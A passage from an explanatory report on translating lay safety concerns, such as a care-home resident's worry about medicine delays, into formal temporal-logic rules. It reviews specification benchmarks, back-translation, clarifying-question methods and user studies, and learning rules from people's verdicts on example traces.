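Later tests used more realistic material. Mendoza and colleagues left out the nl2spec sentences as unrepresentative and gathered 218 real engineering requirements, including the ventilator set and 46 about robots working with people in the nuclear industry. ARTEMIS outperformed the other methods they tested, including nl2spec's. Many of those methods got none of the longer formulas right. Even ARTEMIS produced no acceptable formula for 14 percent of the requirements, with up to 1,000 attempts at each. It used GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, which are well behind current models,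 so the failure rate may now be lower.

The two systems' scores aren't comparable because the standards differ. Cosler and colleagues counted a translation as right only if it matched what the sentence's writer had meant. Mendoza and colleagues gave credit if any of ten candidates matched any reading that experts considered reasonable. This is a fair test of a tool whose user will later choose among the candidates, but when a sentence has dozens of reasonable readings, a system can pass without producing the one the writer meant.

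Both studies also left out the step of mapping words to measurable quantities. The nl2spec sentences used letters in place of facts, and ARTEMIS received a list of the basic facts to use. The equivalent in the care home would be to start the test after someone had already decided what "hurt" means.

In *Leveraging LLMs for Formal Software Requirements*, Beg, O'Donoghue and Monahan (2025) review many more tools and find similarly uneven results. One tool converted 71 percent of a set of Bosch automotive requirements, and another produced hardware-design checks that were 89 percent correct. Language models did best on small, well-defined statements and worse when a specification had to cover several interacting parts. The review lists the shortage of reference datasets among the field's main obstacles.

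### How to score a specification

Besides comparing formulas with a reference answer, testers can grade them using examples. Lahiri recommends two measures of this kind, soundness and completeness. A specification is sound if it accepts correct behavior, which a tester measures by checking that it accepts every pair of an input and its correct output. It is complete if it rejects incorrect behavior, which the tester measures by altering the outputs and calculating the fraction of altered ones that the specification rejects.

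The "common elements" specification, which experts rated strong although an empty list satisfies it, shows why both measures are needed. Besides banning repeats, it says that if a number is in the result, then it is in both input lists. For the input lists 1, 2, 3 and 2, 3, 4, the correct result is 2, 3, but an empty list also passes because it contains no numbers that could break either rule. The corrected specification changes "if … then" to "if and only if," so every shared number must also be in the result.

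| Result | Is it right? | Original specification | Corrected specification |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2, 3 | Yes | Accepts | Accepts |
| 2, 3, 5 | No | Rejects | Rejects |
| 2, 2, 3 | No | Rejects | Rejects |
| 2 | No | Accepts | Rejects |
| (empty) | No | Accepts | Rejects |

The original accepts the correct result, so it is sound on this example, but it rejects only two of the four wrong results. It accepts the empty list because the "if … then" clause restricts only numbers in the result, and an empty list has none. Across the full set of specifications, this kind of automated scoring found three mislabeled ones and two inconsistent ones that the human labelers had missed.

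The method also works on traces. A tester could alter a good trace by sending room 4's medicine to room 9, and the medicine formula would wrongly accept it. But the tester has to think of that alteration. Lahiri notes that a completeness score is only as good as the mistakes used to compute it, which should resemble those that people and machines really make.

Someone also has to say which examples are right. Both versions of the list specification accept [3, 2] as well as [2, 3], which is correct only if the user doesn't care about order. TiCoder, a tool for programmers, gets these judgments from users by showing them such examples to approve or reject.

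### When the rule follows the machine's mistakes

A company might show a language model how its robot works and ask for a specification of what the robot should do. If the robot has a fault, the specification may describe the fault as correct behavior. In October 2026, Wang, Chen and colleagues tested this in *Are LLM-Generated Formal Specifications Faithful to Their Requirements?*, using 903 faulty programs from coding contests. They gave three language models each program and its plain-language requirement, without saying that the program was faulty, and asked for a specification.

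If a specification is faithful, verification should fail because the program violates the requirement. The study sorts the results into classes. The examples below use a hypothetical robot that takes 45 minutes when residents asked for 30, and the percentages are shares of all 903 programs.

| Class | Care-home example | GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.4 mini | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct: exposes the fault | "Deliver within 30 minutes" | 26% | 25% | 24% |
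| Wrong: fails the program but doesn't match the requirement | "Deliver with a glass of water" | 17% | 11% | 12% |
| Misled: copies the fault | "Deliver within 45 minutes" | 3% | 5% | 4% |
| Weak: too loose to expose the fault | "Deliver eventually" | 1% | 4% | 4% |
| Other: no reliable classification | | 34% | 9% | 13% |
| Invalid: not grammatical | | 19% | 46% | 43% |

Misled and weak specifications are the dangerous ones because a faulty program passes verification against them. They are a small share of the total, and all three language models produced more misled specifications than weak ones.

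The one-quarter share rated correct is a rough figure. Software classified each specification by running it on up to 40 test cases. In a sample of 50, it rated 7 of GPT-5.5's specifications correct, while human reviewers rated 15 correct, mostly because the software left complicated specifications unclassified. The software could also overcount, because its test for "correct" didn't check whether a specification rejected good runs, so an overly strict one could pass. The language models also ran with their reasoning modes off. Still, GPT-5.5 wrote a far larger number of grammatical specifications than the other two models but barely more correct ones, which suggests that fluency in the notation and faithfulness to the requirement don't improve together.

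Repeated rounds of repair raised the overall share of correct specifications from 25 to 29 percent, but GPT-5.5 did slightly worse with repair than without it in the same workflow. When a faulty program fails verification, the error message doesn't show whether to fix the specification or leave it alone.

One remedy would be to write the specification before the language model sees the program. Wang, Chen and colleagues tried something close to this on 500 correct programs, giving the language model only the requirement and a list of the program's inputs and outputs. Verification succeeded for 9 percent of the specifications, compared with 23 percent when the model saw only the code. A specification that mirrors the code is easier to prove than one that follows the requirement, so a benchmark that counts finished proofs will tend to favor specifications that are less independent of the code.

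### AuXSpec and the errors that get through

By November 2026, small models trained for the task were outperforming much larger general ones. In *AUXSPEC*, Wang, Yuan and colleagues (2026) write each specification in two forms. One states what makes an answer correct, and the other is a program that can check an answer directly. A proof can then show that the two forms agree on every valid input. Running the program let the team test specifications quickly and use the results to train its models.

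The larger AuXSpec model wrote an acceptable specification on its first attempt for 65.7 percent of 300 test problems, compared with 57.7 percent for Claude Opus 5. On Verina, the AuXSpec model scored 84.5 percent, almost as high as Claude Opus 4.5 scored in April with up to 25 rounds of VeriSpecGen's repairs.

"Acceptable" here means that the specification compiled, passed its tests, and passed an evaluation by language-model judges. To check these results, two of the researchers reviewed 100 specifications from two AuXSpec models that had already passed every automatic check, and confirmed 90. The reviewers didn't know which model had written each specification, and they agreed on all 20 that they both examined. They confirmed 43 of the 50 from the larger model, so somewhat under 60 percent of its first attempts would probably pass both the automatic checks and the human review.

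All ten errors were in the preconditions. The specifications described correct answers properly but left out limits on the inputs, such as the permitted range of a number or the format of a time. A care-home rule with this kind of error might get the 30 minutes right and still require the robot to deliver medicine to a resident in the hospital. The residents might not notice the omission, since everyone at the meeting would be picturing a resident at home.

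### Back-translation

Residents can't read a Lean specification, but a language model can describe it to them. In back-translation, software writes a plain-language paraphrase from the formal rule alone, and someone compares it with the original statement. If "The robot delivers the medicine within 30 minutes" comes back as "The robot delivers the medicine within 30 hours," anyone can see that the meaning has changed.

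The weakness is that the trip out and the trip back can contain the same error. Suppose a resident says, "The robot mustn't come in until I answer the door." The obvious formula uses the "until" operator:

¬enter U answer

In standard temporal logic, "until" also requires the second event to happen eventually. If the resident never answers, the robot therefore violates the formula even if it stays in the hallway, which is not what the resident meant. Translating the formula back into English hides this error because the natural paraphrase, "The robot doesn't enter until the resident answers," turns the logical "until" back into the English one and matches the original statement almost word for word.

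Using a different language model to translate the formal rule back into plain language may help with errors peculiar to one model, but it won't help much here because any fluent translator would choose the word "until." A paraphrase that stated the consequences ("If the resident never answers, the robot has broken this rule") would expose the problem.

AuXSpec offers some evidence of how often a shared error can survive a comparison, although it compares two formal versions of a specification rather than two pieces of English. One researcher checked the 300 test problems against their plain descriptions and found nine in which both versions contained the same error. Wang, Yuan and colleagues had already proved that the two versions agreed in these nine problems, but the proofs could not reveal an error that both versions shared.

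Human review wasn't enough either, since attempts to write proofs exposed two errors that the reviewer had missed. In one, the specification looked right, but the computer grouped its parts differently than a person would, so the rule rejected every possible answer. A language model asked to paraphrase that specification might well have read it as the reviewer did.

### Tasks that come with an answer

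Every benchmark described here relies on someone who knows the right answer. Contest problems come with test cases, and the people who write them have already settled awkward details, such as what to do in a tie. Wang, Chen and colleagues acknowledge that contest problems are more detailed and less ambiguous than industrial requirements. Industrial requirements are in turn much more precise than a public concern such as "Don't leave people waiting for their medicine."

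None of these tests used statements from laypeople. The Milan study came closest to a care home setting, with scenarios that drew on earlier work that included a trial of a service robot in the homes of older adults. But the researchers wrote the reference requirements, and the pipeline's input describes a robot's tasks and surroundings rather than the worries of the people living with it.

High scores are still useful to a care home because they suggest that once the residents have settled what counts as a request, whose medicine it is and how long is too long, a language model can often write the formula, and tests can catch many of its mistakes. The scores don't show that a model can settle those questions, because somebody had already settled them in the benchmarks.

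A benchmark for lay concerns could ask residents to label traces as acceptable or unacceptable, then score each formula against their labels. However, the labels might conflict. If one resident accepts a 25-minute wait and another doesn't, a 30-minute rule is complete by the first resident's labels but incomplete by the second's.

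## User studies of clarifying questions that resolve ambiguity

The simplest way to find out what a resident means is to ask. But a concern like "Don't leave people waiting for their medicine" could prompt dozens of questions, and few residents would answer them all. The interviewer, whether a person or a program, therefore has to choose questions that ordinary people can answer and that each resolve much of the ambiguity.

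### What the sentence leaves open

The resident's sentence has at least five kinds of ambiguity:

| Kind | What is unclear | A question that would help |
|---|---|---|
| Vague words | What counts as "waiting" | Is someone waiting if they're asleep when the dose is due? |
| Scope | Whether "people" means everyone, every time | Can one person wait an hour if the rest wait five minutes? |
| Missing exceptions | When the robot should hold back | What if the last dose was only an hour ago? |
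| Missing time limits | When the clock starts, and how long is too long | Does the wait begin when you ask? |
| Unstated priorities | What matters more than speed | Should the robot slow down for someone unsteady on their feet? |

*Reasoning about Intent for Ambiguous Requests* (2025) describes a list of the kinds of ambiguity found in questions about short stories, which covers unclear pronouns, times, events and levels of detail. It doesn't include missing exceptions or unstated priorities, presumably because the events in a story have already happened. A safety rule has to cover events that haven't happened yet, and the resident may never have thought about them.

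Some differences in interpretation don't matter. *Diversity is Not Ambiguity* (2026) counts two answers as separate interpretations only if giving one makes the other false or inapplicable. If someone asks where the oldest bristlecone pine is, "in California" and "on a certain peak in California" don't conflict. Formal rules allow a more precise test, which is whether some trace satisfies one reading and violates the other.

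Here are three readings of the medicine sentence, each written for a single resident:

- Request: □(request → ◇≤30 delivery)
- Schedule: □(due → ◇≤30 delivery)
- Message: □(request → ◇≤30 (delivery ∨ nurse_told))

Request measures the wait from when the resident asks, and Schedule measures it from the time on the prescription. Under Message, "leave people waiting" means abandoning them. The ∨ means "or," so the robot complies if it either delivers the medicine or tells a nurse about the delay within 30 minutes.

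One scenario is enough to separate each pair:

| Pair | Scenario | Verdicts |
|---|---|---|
| Request and Schedule | Dose due at 9:00. Resident asks at 9:40. Delivery at 10:00. | Request satisfied, Schedule violated |
| Request and Message | Dose due at 9:00. Resident asks at 9:00. Robot tells a nurse at 9:10. Delivery at 9:45. | Request violated, Message satisfied |
| Schedule and Message | Resident asks at 8:15. Dose due at 9:00. Delivery at 9:05, with no word to a nurse. | Schedule satisfied, Message violated |

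A resident who has never seen a formula can say whether each of these mornings would be acceptable.

### How a machine chooses a question

Like ARTEMIS, software can generate several candidate formulas and ask the user about a trace on which they disagree. When there are many such traces, the software needs a way to rank them. A standard measure, which the statistician Dennis Lindley proposed in 1956, is expected information gain:

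EIG(question) = H(reading) − E[H(reading | answer)]

H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty in bits. If n readings are equally likely, H is log₂ n, so four readings give 2 bits. E means the average over the possible answers, weighted by how likely each one is. The formula therefore gives how much uncertainty a question removes on average.

To work through an example, add a fourth reading, Combined, which starts the clock when the dose is due and also accepts a message to a nurse. Suppose all four readings are equally likely, and consider two questions:

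1. Your dose is due at 9:00. You ask for it at 9:40, and the robot brings it at 10:00. Is that all right?
2. You ask at 8:15 for a dose due at 9:00. The robot tells a nurse at 8:20 and brings the dose at 9:05. Is that all right?

The answer to question 1 is "yes" under the Request and Message readings and "no" under Schedule and Combined, so either answer leaves two readings, or 1 bit of uncertainty. The answer to question 2 is "no" only under Request. A "no" would therefore identify the reading, but it has only a one-in-four chance, and a "yes" would leave three readings (1.58 bits).

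Question 1: 2 − (½ × 1 + ½ × 1) = 1 bit

Question 2: 2 − (¼ × 0 + ¾ × 1.58) = 0.81 bits

Question 1 is better. If the software follows it with the scenario in which the robot tells a nurse at 9:10, the two answers together identify the reading.

This calculation assumes that people's answers always match what they mean. In *BED-LLM*, Choudhury, Williamson and colleagues (2025) warn against that assumption and use an equivalent form of the formula, H(answer) − E[H(answer | reading)]. The second term is the uncertainty that would remain about the answer even if the software knew the right reading. Suppose residents mix up the times in question 1 and answer wrongly in 15 percent of cases. The gain from question 1 falls from 1 bit to 0.39, and question 2 becomes the better choice if people can answer it reliably.

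Choudhury and colleagues tested the method on the game 20 Questions. The language model lists possible answers, discards those that conflict with what it has learned, proposes several questions, and asks the one with the highest expected gain. The method raised GPT-4o's success rate at guessing animals from 45 percent to 93 percent. When GPT-4o chose from the same kind of candidate questions without calculating expected gain, it reached 70 percent. But another language model, rather than a person, answered the questions, and an animal's properties are clearer than a resident's wishes.

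### Programmers judging examples

*LLM-based Test-driven Interactive Code Generation* (Fakhoury, Naik and colleagues, 2024) describes a user study of a simpler version of this approach. Its tool, TiCoder, generates several programs from a description and looks for an example that splits them evenly. It scores each example by dividing the number of programs in the smaller group by the number in the larger, so question 1 above would score 1 and question 2 would score ⅓. It then discards the programs that conflict with the user's answer.

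Fifteen people each did three tasks that required finding the correct program among a language model's suggestions. They did one task without help. In another, TiCoder showed them two example inputs with their outputs and asked whether each output was right. In the third, it showed only the inputs and asked what the outputs should be.

Participants got 40 percent of the tasks right without TiCoder and 84 percent with the version that asked them to judge examples. With the version that asked them to supply the outputs, they got 64 percent right, which was not a statistically significant improvement over working without TiCoder. Both versions reduced the mental effort that participants reported, and neither made the tasks take significantly longer. Part of the gain may have come from having fewer programs to inspect, since correct answers cut the list from five to three or four.

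One task shows why judging an output was easier than supplying one. The program had to find the smallest number missing from a list, counting from 0. For the list 1, 2, 4, 6, the answer is 0. Everyone who saw 0 as the proposed output accepted it, but half of those who had to supply the output wrote 3. Fakhoury and colleagues point out that if TiCoder had proposed 3, some people might have accepted that too. Such a mistake makes TiCoder discard every correct program, so the researchers consider an option to skip a question essential.

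The study's 15 participants were programmers, not laypeople. Six worked in industry and nine were PhD students, although Lahiri, one of the study's authors, later described them as professional developers. Eleven had more than five years' experience with Python. The participants also knew from the task description what the program was meant to do, whereas a resident may still be deciding what the robot should do.

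### Laypeople and a chatbot

An earlier study, *Eliciting Human Preferences with Language Models* (Li, Tamkin and colleagues, 2023), introduced generative active task elicitation, in which a language model interviews someone and then predicts that person's judgments. Most of the 388 participants were members of the public recruited online, with some computer science students added for one task.

Participants had to convey which online articles they would like to read, when it is ethical to steal a loaf of bread, and what a valid email address looks like. GPT-4 interviewed some of them for five minutes, using edge cases, yes/no questions or open-ended questions. Others wrote a paragraph about their preferences. For the articles task, two other groups labeled existing examples.

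Everyone then judged a set of new cases. GPT-4 read each person's earlier answers and estimated the probability that the person would say yes to each case. Li and colleagues measured how much the interview changed the probability GPT-4 gave to the person's actual answer, and they gave more credit to methods that improved it quickly.

Interviews improved predictions in all three tasks, although in the email address task only the edge cases made a statistically significant difference. By the time-weighted score, interviews beat written paragraphs in seven of ten comparisons. Yes/no questions did better than paragraphs on every task, though the evidence for the bread task was inconclusive. People found interviews no more demanding than writing, and often less demanding.

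The written paragraphs for email addresses made the predictions slightly worse. One participant wrote that an address should end in ".com" or "co.uk," but then accepted one ending in ".edu." That person could recognize a valid address but couldn't state the rule. A resident who says "never more than 30 minutes" might likewise accept 40 minutes during a fire drill.

These results support asking laypeople about specific cases, but nobody in the study had to approve a rule. GPT-4 predicted directly from the transcript, so an interview could improve its predictions without producing anything a verifier could use.

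### Language models as interviewers

More recent systems interview people about software requirements. *LLMREI* (2025) tested two chatbots in 33 simulated interviews and checked the transcripts for mistakes that human interviewers commonly make. It suggests using the chatbots to reach many people early in a project, while human interviewers handle sensitive or complex subjects. *ReqElicitGym* (2026) provides a test environment for such chatbots and evaluates seven language models. According to *From Chat to Interview* (2026), that evaluation found that models in free-form chat often miss unstated requirements, and ask generic questions early on.

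In a pilot with 40 people, *AInterviewer* (2026) compared a chatbot with trained human interviewers. The chatbot's interviews produced more text in total because it wrote questions faster. More text doesn't necessarily contain more requirements, and the developers say the result doesn't mean the chatbot can replace experts.

*Let Me Clarify* (2026) is closer to the care home's problem. Thirty-two people, almost all regular users of language models, turned their preferences about writing into attributes that software could measure. Under the instructions, accepting an attribute meant that it was relevant to what they wanted, not that the software measured it correctly. Similarly, a resident could confirm that waiting time matters without confirming that the robot's clock measures it correctly.

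Simulated users are cheaper than real ones, but they may be poor substitutes on ethical questions, which matter most here. Li and colleagues had GPT-4 play people with various backgrounds and beliefs. It reproduced the human results well on questions about articles and email addresses, but not on the ethics of stealing bread.

### Readings that the model never considers

A model can only ask about the readings it has generated. Perhaps the resident who complained about waiting meant having to stay in her room until the robot came, and she wants it to find her in the garden. None of the four readings (Request, Schedule, Message and Combined) covers this. The software could ask two well-chosen questions, rule out three readings and treat the fourth as certain, though it would also be wrong. According to *On the Pros and Cons of Active Learning for Moral Preference Elicitation* (2024), one of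 the main obstacles to choosing questions adaptively is that the person's real way of deciding may not be among the hypotheses.

Choudhury and colleagues found that language models tend to be overconfident about a few possibilities, even with careful prompting. They therefore request possibilities in varied batches, remove duplicates, discard any that conflict with earlier answers, and treat the rest as equally likely. When GPT-4o relied on its own unfiltered guesses instead, its success rate on animals fell from 93 percent to 25 percent. However, even varied batches include only possibilities the model can generate.

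An open-ended question such as "What else bothers you about getting your medicine?" lets the resident mention the garden. But it takes more effort to answer than a yes/no question, and someone has to turn the reply into a new formal reading.

### How many questions people will answer

Experts found 64 readings of one ventilator requirement. Identifying the intended one takes at least six yes/no questions, even if every question halves the remaining readings and every answer is right. The robotic dressing project ended with 117 requirements, so even two questions about each would add up to 234.

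Saracay, Schmidt and Guestrin (2026), in *Beyond expert users*, limited the shopping assistants in their benchmark to 20 clarifying questions per conversation, based on earlier estimates of when people drop out. A short exchange seems to burden few people, though. In an experiment described below, only 17 percent of people who answered two multiple-choice questions per task agreed that this took extra effort.

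Training can help models make better use of a small number of questions. Without it, language models recognize ambiguity but rarely ask clarifying questions, according to *Knowing but Not Showing* (2026). *SpeakRL* (2025) used 25,000 synthetic conversations to train a model, rewarding it for asking the right question at the right time. The trained model completed more tasks in shorter dialogues. *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction* (2026) reports a study with human participants in which a trained assistant got closer to the intended result than the original model. It asked fewer yes/no questions, which makes sense because a yes/no answer provides at most one bit of information. People also hedged and speculated less in their replies.

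Asking different residents different questions also saves effort. This works for gathering exceptions, but one resident's answer can't settle the time limit if residents disagree about it.

### Preferences that people form on the spot

Saracay and colleagues argue that people often construct preferences during the conversation, so a resident may not yet have a meaning in mind for the interviewer to find. They asked 25 people about ten features of a sweater, such as its neckline and material. Participants could answer directly, ask for examples, or ask for an explanation. No one answered all ten questions directly. Participants stated a preference 85 percent of the time after seeing examples they had requested, and 75 percent of the time after explanations.

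Those percentages include any written answer, so they don't show whether the preference was firm. A resident who has never thought about when a wait begins may say "when I ask" only because the interviewer needs an answer.

Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024), in *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, tested whether people give the same answer when a question is repeated. In two studies, with 30 and 82 participants, they asked which of two patients should receive a kidney, and repeated some of the questions in up to ten sessions over two weeks. In the larger study, participants almost never changed their minds when one choice was clearly better. Across both studies, participants' answers to controversial cases changed about 10 to 18 percent of the time, and more often when they found the decision hard.

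That is about the error rate that cut the value of question 1 by more than half. It also means most people were fairly consistent even about hard cases, so the findings don't justify dismissing their answers as made up. A care home could repeat its most important questions a week later and treat any answer that changes as unsettled. This would identify unstable answers but not make them stable, and it would use up some of the residents' patience.

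### What questions do to the person answering

*SparkMe* (2026), which describes an AI interviewer, defines a leading question as one that "introduces new content, embeds presuppositions, or evaluates the interviewee's response." By that definition, every scenario in this section is leading, because the resident never mentioned a nurse or a prescription time. An interviewer that never introduced new content could not ask about exceptions the resident had missed.

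Li and colleagues checked whether their interviews had changed people's views by comparing the final judgments of people GPT-4 had interviewed with those of people who had only written a paragraph. They found no shift. This is reassuring about neutral questions, but it doesn't address deliberate attempts by an AI to persuade people. Each method also had only about 20 to 30 participants per task, and the comparison would miss changes that canceled out across a group.

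Clarifying questions had a different effect in another experiment, where people who answered them checked the result less carefully. In *Is That Clear?*, Zheng, Zheng and colleagues (2026) gave 180 people everyday decisions, such as choosing earbuds or an apartment. Half answered two questions about their preferences before seeing each recommendation. Everyone saw three recommendations, two of which broke a requirement displayed on the screen. All three matched the preferences people had given.

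People who had answered questions felt that the assistant understood them better. They spent an average of 55 seconds reading each recommendation, compared with 81 seconds for people who had not answered questions, and accepted 52 percent of the faulty recommendations unchanged, compared with 39 percent. They also accepted good recommendations more often, so the questions had some benefit.

People had the most trouble catching errors in the parts of the decision that the questions had covered. They accepted 60 percent of recommendations with an error there, compared with 43 percent when the error was elsewhere. In one scenario, the assistant asked whether they wanted to install a smart lock themselves. It could then follow their answer but still recommend a lock that would arrive after the installation deadline.

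The same could happen with the medicine rule. A resident says that the wait should begin when she asks, and the finished rule starts it then. Because she sees her own choice in the rule, she may not notice that the limit is 60 minutes instead of 30. Her answer improved the rule, but her approval is now weaker evidence that the rest of it is right.

Zheng and colleagues suggest showing users which requirements the software has checked, adding automatic checks on the topics it asked about, and prompting users to compare the result with their original requirements. They haven't tested these remedies. A care home could also ask residents who hadn't answered the questions to review the rule, since they wouldn't see their own answers in it.

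## Inferring a rule from people's verdicts on examples

Clarifying questions can only help choose among readings that a person or a language model has already thought of. Another approach is for a program to generate every formula up to a certain length, then describe sequences of events to a resident, who says whether each was acceptable without ever seeing a formula. The program discards the formulas that conflict with her answers until all those left mean the same thing.

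The survey *Temporal logics and formal synthesis for robot planning and control* (2026) describes two main ways to get a temporal rule for a robot. One is to learn the rule from good and bad examples. The other is to write it, either as a formula or in an easier form that translates into one.

### How the search works

A program from the University of Liverpool asks users for little more than verdicts. Roy and Huang (2026), in *Active Learning of Temporal Specifications through Distinguishing Queries*, point out that earlier programs also asked users whether the current formula was exactly right and, if it wasn't, for an example that proved it wrong. People who can't read formulas can't answer that, so Roy and Huang dropped the question. Their program works like this:

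1. The user judges a few starting traces.
2. The program builds formulas from a list of basic facts and logical operators, shortest first, and keeps those that agree with every verdict so far. The shortest becomes its working guess.
3. The program picks a rival formula and looks for a distinguishing trace, which satisfies either the guess or the rival and violates the other. If no such trace exists, the two formulas mean the same thing, and the program drops the rival without asking anything.
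4. The user judges the distinguishing trace, and the program deletes every formula that disagrees with the verdict. If that includes the guess, the rival replaces it.
5. The program repeats steps 3 and 4 until every remaining formula means the same as the guess.

Each verdict eliminates either the guess or the rival, and usually many other formulas. If the right formula is in the set and every verdict is correct, the program ends with that formula or an equivalent one.

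Roy and Huang's example is a robot that picks things up and delivers them. The user wants a delivery after every pickup and before the next one. Here are three of the candidate formulas, with the verdicts that separate them:

| Trace | □(pickup → ◇delivery) | □(pickup → ○◇delivery) | □(pickup → ○(¬pickup U delivery)) | User's verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pickup, then delivery | Satisfied | Satisfied | Satisfied | Acceptable |
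| Pickup and delivery at the same moment | Satisfied | Violated | Violated | Unacceptable |
| Pickup, pickup, delivery | Satisfied | Satisfied | Violated | Unacceptable |

The first formula allows the delivery to happen at the same moment as the pickup, so the second verdict eliminates it. The second formula requires a later delivery but lets one delivery count for two pickups, so the third verdict eliminates it. Only the third formula matches all of the user's verdicts.

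The program can also prompt the user for a hint in plain language, such as whether something required is missing. In this run, the user replied that the object should be delivered after a pickup, and the program first searched the formulas that fit the reply. It found the right formula after 16 verdicts, including two on the starting traces, compared with 20 without the hint.

The trace in the last row resembles the earlier mix-up between rooms 4 and 9. Residents might not think to rule it out in advance, but anyone who heard it had happened would object.

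The final formula may be too strict for a care home, though, because it also forbids the robot from collecting two residents' tablets and delivering both on the same trip. A resident might want the number of deliveries to match the number of pickups, but temporal logic can't express that when the numbers have no upper limit, so no formula in the set would be right.

### Results with a simulated teacher

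Roy and Huang tested the program on 36 target formulas, running it five times on each. Twenty formulas involved three abstract events that could happen in any order. The other 16 described tasks in four small simulated worlds, such as one where a taxi has to collect a passenger. When the program compared its guess with every rival, it found a correct formula in all 180 runs, with up to 5.1 million candidates to search. It needed an average of 16.2 verdicts for the abstract events and 12.5 for the simulated worlds, including verdicts on the random traces it started with.

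Comparing the guess with only three rivals per round saved at most four verdicts on average but made the program much less reliable. Depending on how it ordered the rivals, the program succeeded in 64 to 100 of the 100 runs with abstract events and in 40 to 64 of the 80 runs in simulated worlds.

A formula counted as correct if it agreed with the target on everything that could happen in the simulated world. For the taxi, "the passenger arrives" was equivalent to "the taxi picks up the passenger, and then the passenger arrives," because the passenger had no other way to travel. This means fewer questions but makes the rule depend on the simulation. If medicine in a simulated care home always came from the dispensary, the program wouldn't ask whether it had to. The finished rule might then allow the robot to deliver tablets that somebody had left on its tray.

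When the program used hints to exclude formulas, it needed up to 16 percent fewer verdicts if the hints were correct, but its success rate fell to between 54 and 74 percent if they were wrong. Using hints only to decide which rival formulas to compare first was safe even when the hints were wrong, but it saved almost no verdicts.

The teacher in these experiments was a program, and no people took part. The program checked each trace against the target formula, so its verdicts were always correct, consistent and definite. Roy and Huang leave human users and mistaken verdicts to future work.

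They also told the program how long the target formula was, to within one symbol, and no target had more than seven symbols. The medicine rule would be longer, because this logic has no clock and can only refer to "the next moment." If a moment lasts 15 minutes, the obvious way to write the 30-minute limit takes ten symbols:

□(request → (delivery ∨ ○(delivery ∨ ○delivery)))

A single run with a limit of nine symbols generated 31.4 million formulas and used 3.4 gigabytes of memory. Each extra symbol multiplies the number of formulas by roughly seven or eight.

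A simpler way to find a time limit is to keep halving the range it could fall in. If the limit is below 64 minutes, people first judge a 32-minute wait, then a wait of 16 or 48 minutes depending on their verdict, and so on. Six verdicts are enough to find the limit to within a minute.

### How many verdicts a guarantee takes

To find out how often an existing rule is wrong, the care home's manager could draw new traces at random from the robot's ordinary work, ask residents to judge them, and check whether the rule agrees with every verdict.

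If the rule is wrong about more than a fraction ε of traces, the probability that it still agrees with P correct verdicts is less than (1 − ε)ᴾ, which is at most exp(−εP). To keep that probability to δ or less, the manager needs:

P ≥ ln(1/δ) / ε

For 95 percent confidence, δ is 0.05 and ln(1/δ) is about 3. Ruling out an error rate above 5 percent therefore takes about 60 traces, and ruling out one above 0.1 percent takes about 3,000. At ten seconds per verdict, the first test takes ten minutes and the second takes more than eight hours. The manager has to settle on the rule before drawing the traces, so if a test fails and an engineer changes the rule, the manager has to draw a full new set.

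People's verdicts on examples can't practically rule out errors that cause rare disasters. Suppose the robot makes 100 deliveries a day, and the rule wrongly permits something that injures a resident once in a thousand years, about the injury threshold used earlier for illustration. That is one delivery in 36.5 million. Ruling out an error this rare would take about 110 million verdicts, or 35 years of judging without a break.

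The calculation also counts all errors equally. A rule that is wrong about one delivery in a thousand might let the robot arrive a minute late or drive into someone who has fallen. Residents could judge 3,000 ordinary deliveries without seeing a fall.

Roy and Huang randomly tested the wrong formulas that their program had produced when it compared only three rivals per round. With abstract events, 60 random traces exposed all 44 wrong formulas. In the simulated worlds, 60 traces exposed only 3 of 135, and 300 traces exposed 21. The undetected formulas disagreed with the target on at most about 0.2 percent of random traces, so each had at least an 89 percent chance of passing 60 tests.

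Using distinguishing traces is a better way to find such cases because the program searches for them instead of waiting for them to turn up. But the search covers only the basic facts on the program's list, so if "a resident is on the floor" isn't one of them, no trace will include a fall.

### When a verdict is wrong

Like TiCoder, Roy and Huang's program can lose the right answer after a single mistaken verdict. People's verdicts vary when a question is repeated, as Boerstler and colleagues showed with the kidney questions. A resident who gets one verdict in ten wrong has about a 19 percent chance of getting all 16 right.

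Random testing has the same problem. If that resident judged the traces, a perfect rule would pass a 60-trace test only about once in 550 attempts. Even if only one verdict in a thousand were wrong, a perfect rule would fail the 3,000-trace test 95 percent of the time.

People are most likely to make mistakes near the boundary between acceptable and unacceptable, which is where a program learns the most from asking. *Malicious Omissions and Errors in Answers to Membership Queries* (Angluin, Kriķis and colleagues, 1997) describes how this problem defeated Lang and Baum's attempt to teach a program to recognize handwritten digits. The program asked people about images halfway between a 5 and a 7, which looked like random blurs, and their answers were too inconsistent to use. Many distinguishing traces, such as "pickup, pickup, delivery", are much easier to judge. But a search for a time limit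 always ends with cases that are hard to tell apart, when the program asks whether 30 minutes is acceptable and 31 isn't.

Repeating each question helps if the mistakes are random. A resident who is wrong one time in ten could judge each trace three times, and the program could take the majority verdict. This would reduce the error rate to 2.8 percent and raise the chance of getting all 16 verdicts right to 63 percent, but it would take 48 questions. Repeating the questions wouldn't help if she had misunderstood the scenario and gave the same wrong answer every time. Angluin and colleagues call such errors persistent.

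They also consider people who can answer "I don't know." In one version, the final rule can classify those cases either way. That makes sense for handwriting, where the label given to a blur hardly matters. But a resident might be unsure whether the robot should squeeze past someone who has fallen, and how the rule classifies that case matters a great deal. When people's answers can be wrong, their methods also require a reliable reply when they ask whether the whole rule is right, the question Roy and Huang dropped.

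A more forgiving approach makes a formula less probable after a disagreement instead of deleting it. *Interactive Robot Training for Non-Markov Tasks* (Shah, Wadhwania and Shah, 2020) did this with a robot that learned to set a dinner table. People demonstrated the task, and the robot then performed the version whose acceptability was most uncertain and asked for a verdict. In a study with real users, the robot's final probability distribution over formulas had an average similarity of 0.86 to the correct rule, where 1 is a perfect match. This is the most direct evidence here that people's verdicts can teach a machine a temporal rule, though a safety rule with the same similarity score could still lack an essential clause.

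### Starting from a sentence and one demonstration

A resident who has to judge 16 traces for each rule may lose patience. Gavran, Darulova and Majumdar (2020), in *Interactive Synthesis of Temporal Specifications from Examples and Natural Language*, reduced the number of questions by getting more information at the start. In their program, LtlTalk, the user types a command and demonstrates it once by steering a simulated robot. LtlTalk then generates up to five formulas that fit the demonstration, favoring those whose terms resemble the words of the command.

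In the main LtlTalk example, the command is to take one red item from a certain square. The formulas that fit the demonstration include "take one item," "take one red item" and "take every red item." LtlTalk shows the robot taking a green item. The user rejects this, which eliminates "take one item." LtlTalk then shows the robot taking one of two red items. The user accepts this, which eliminates "take every red item."

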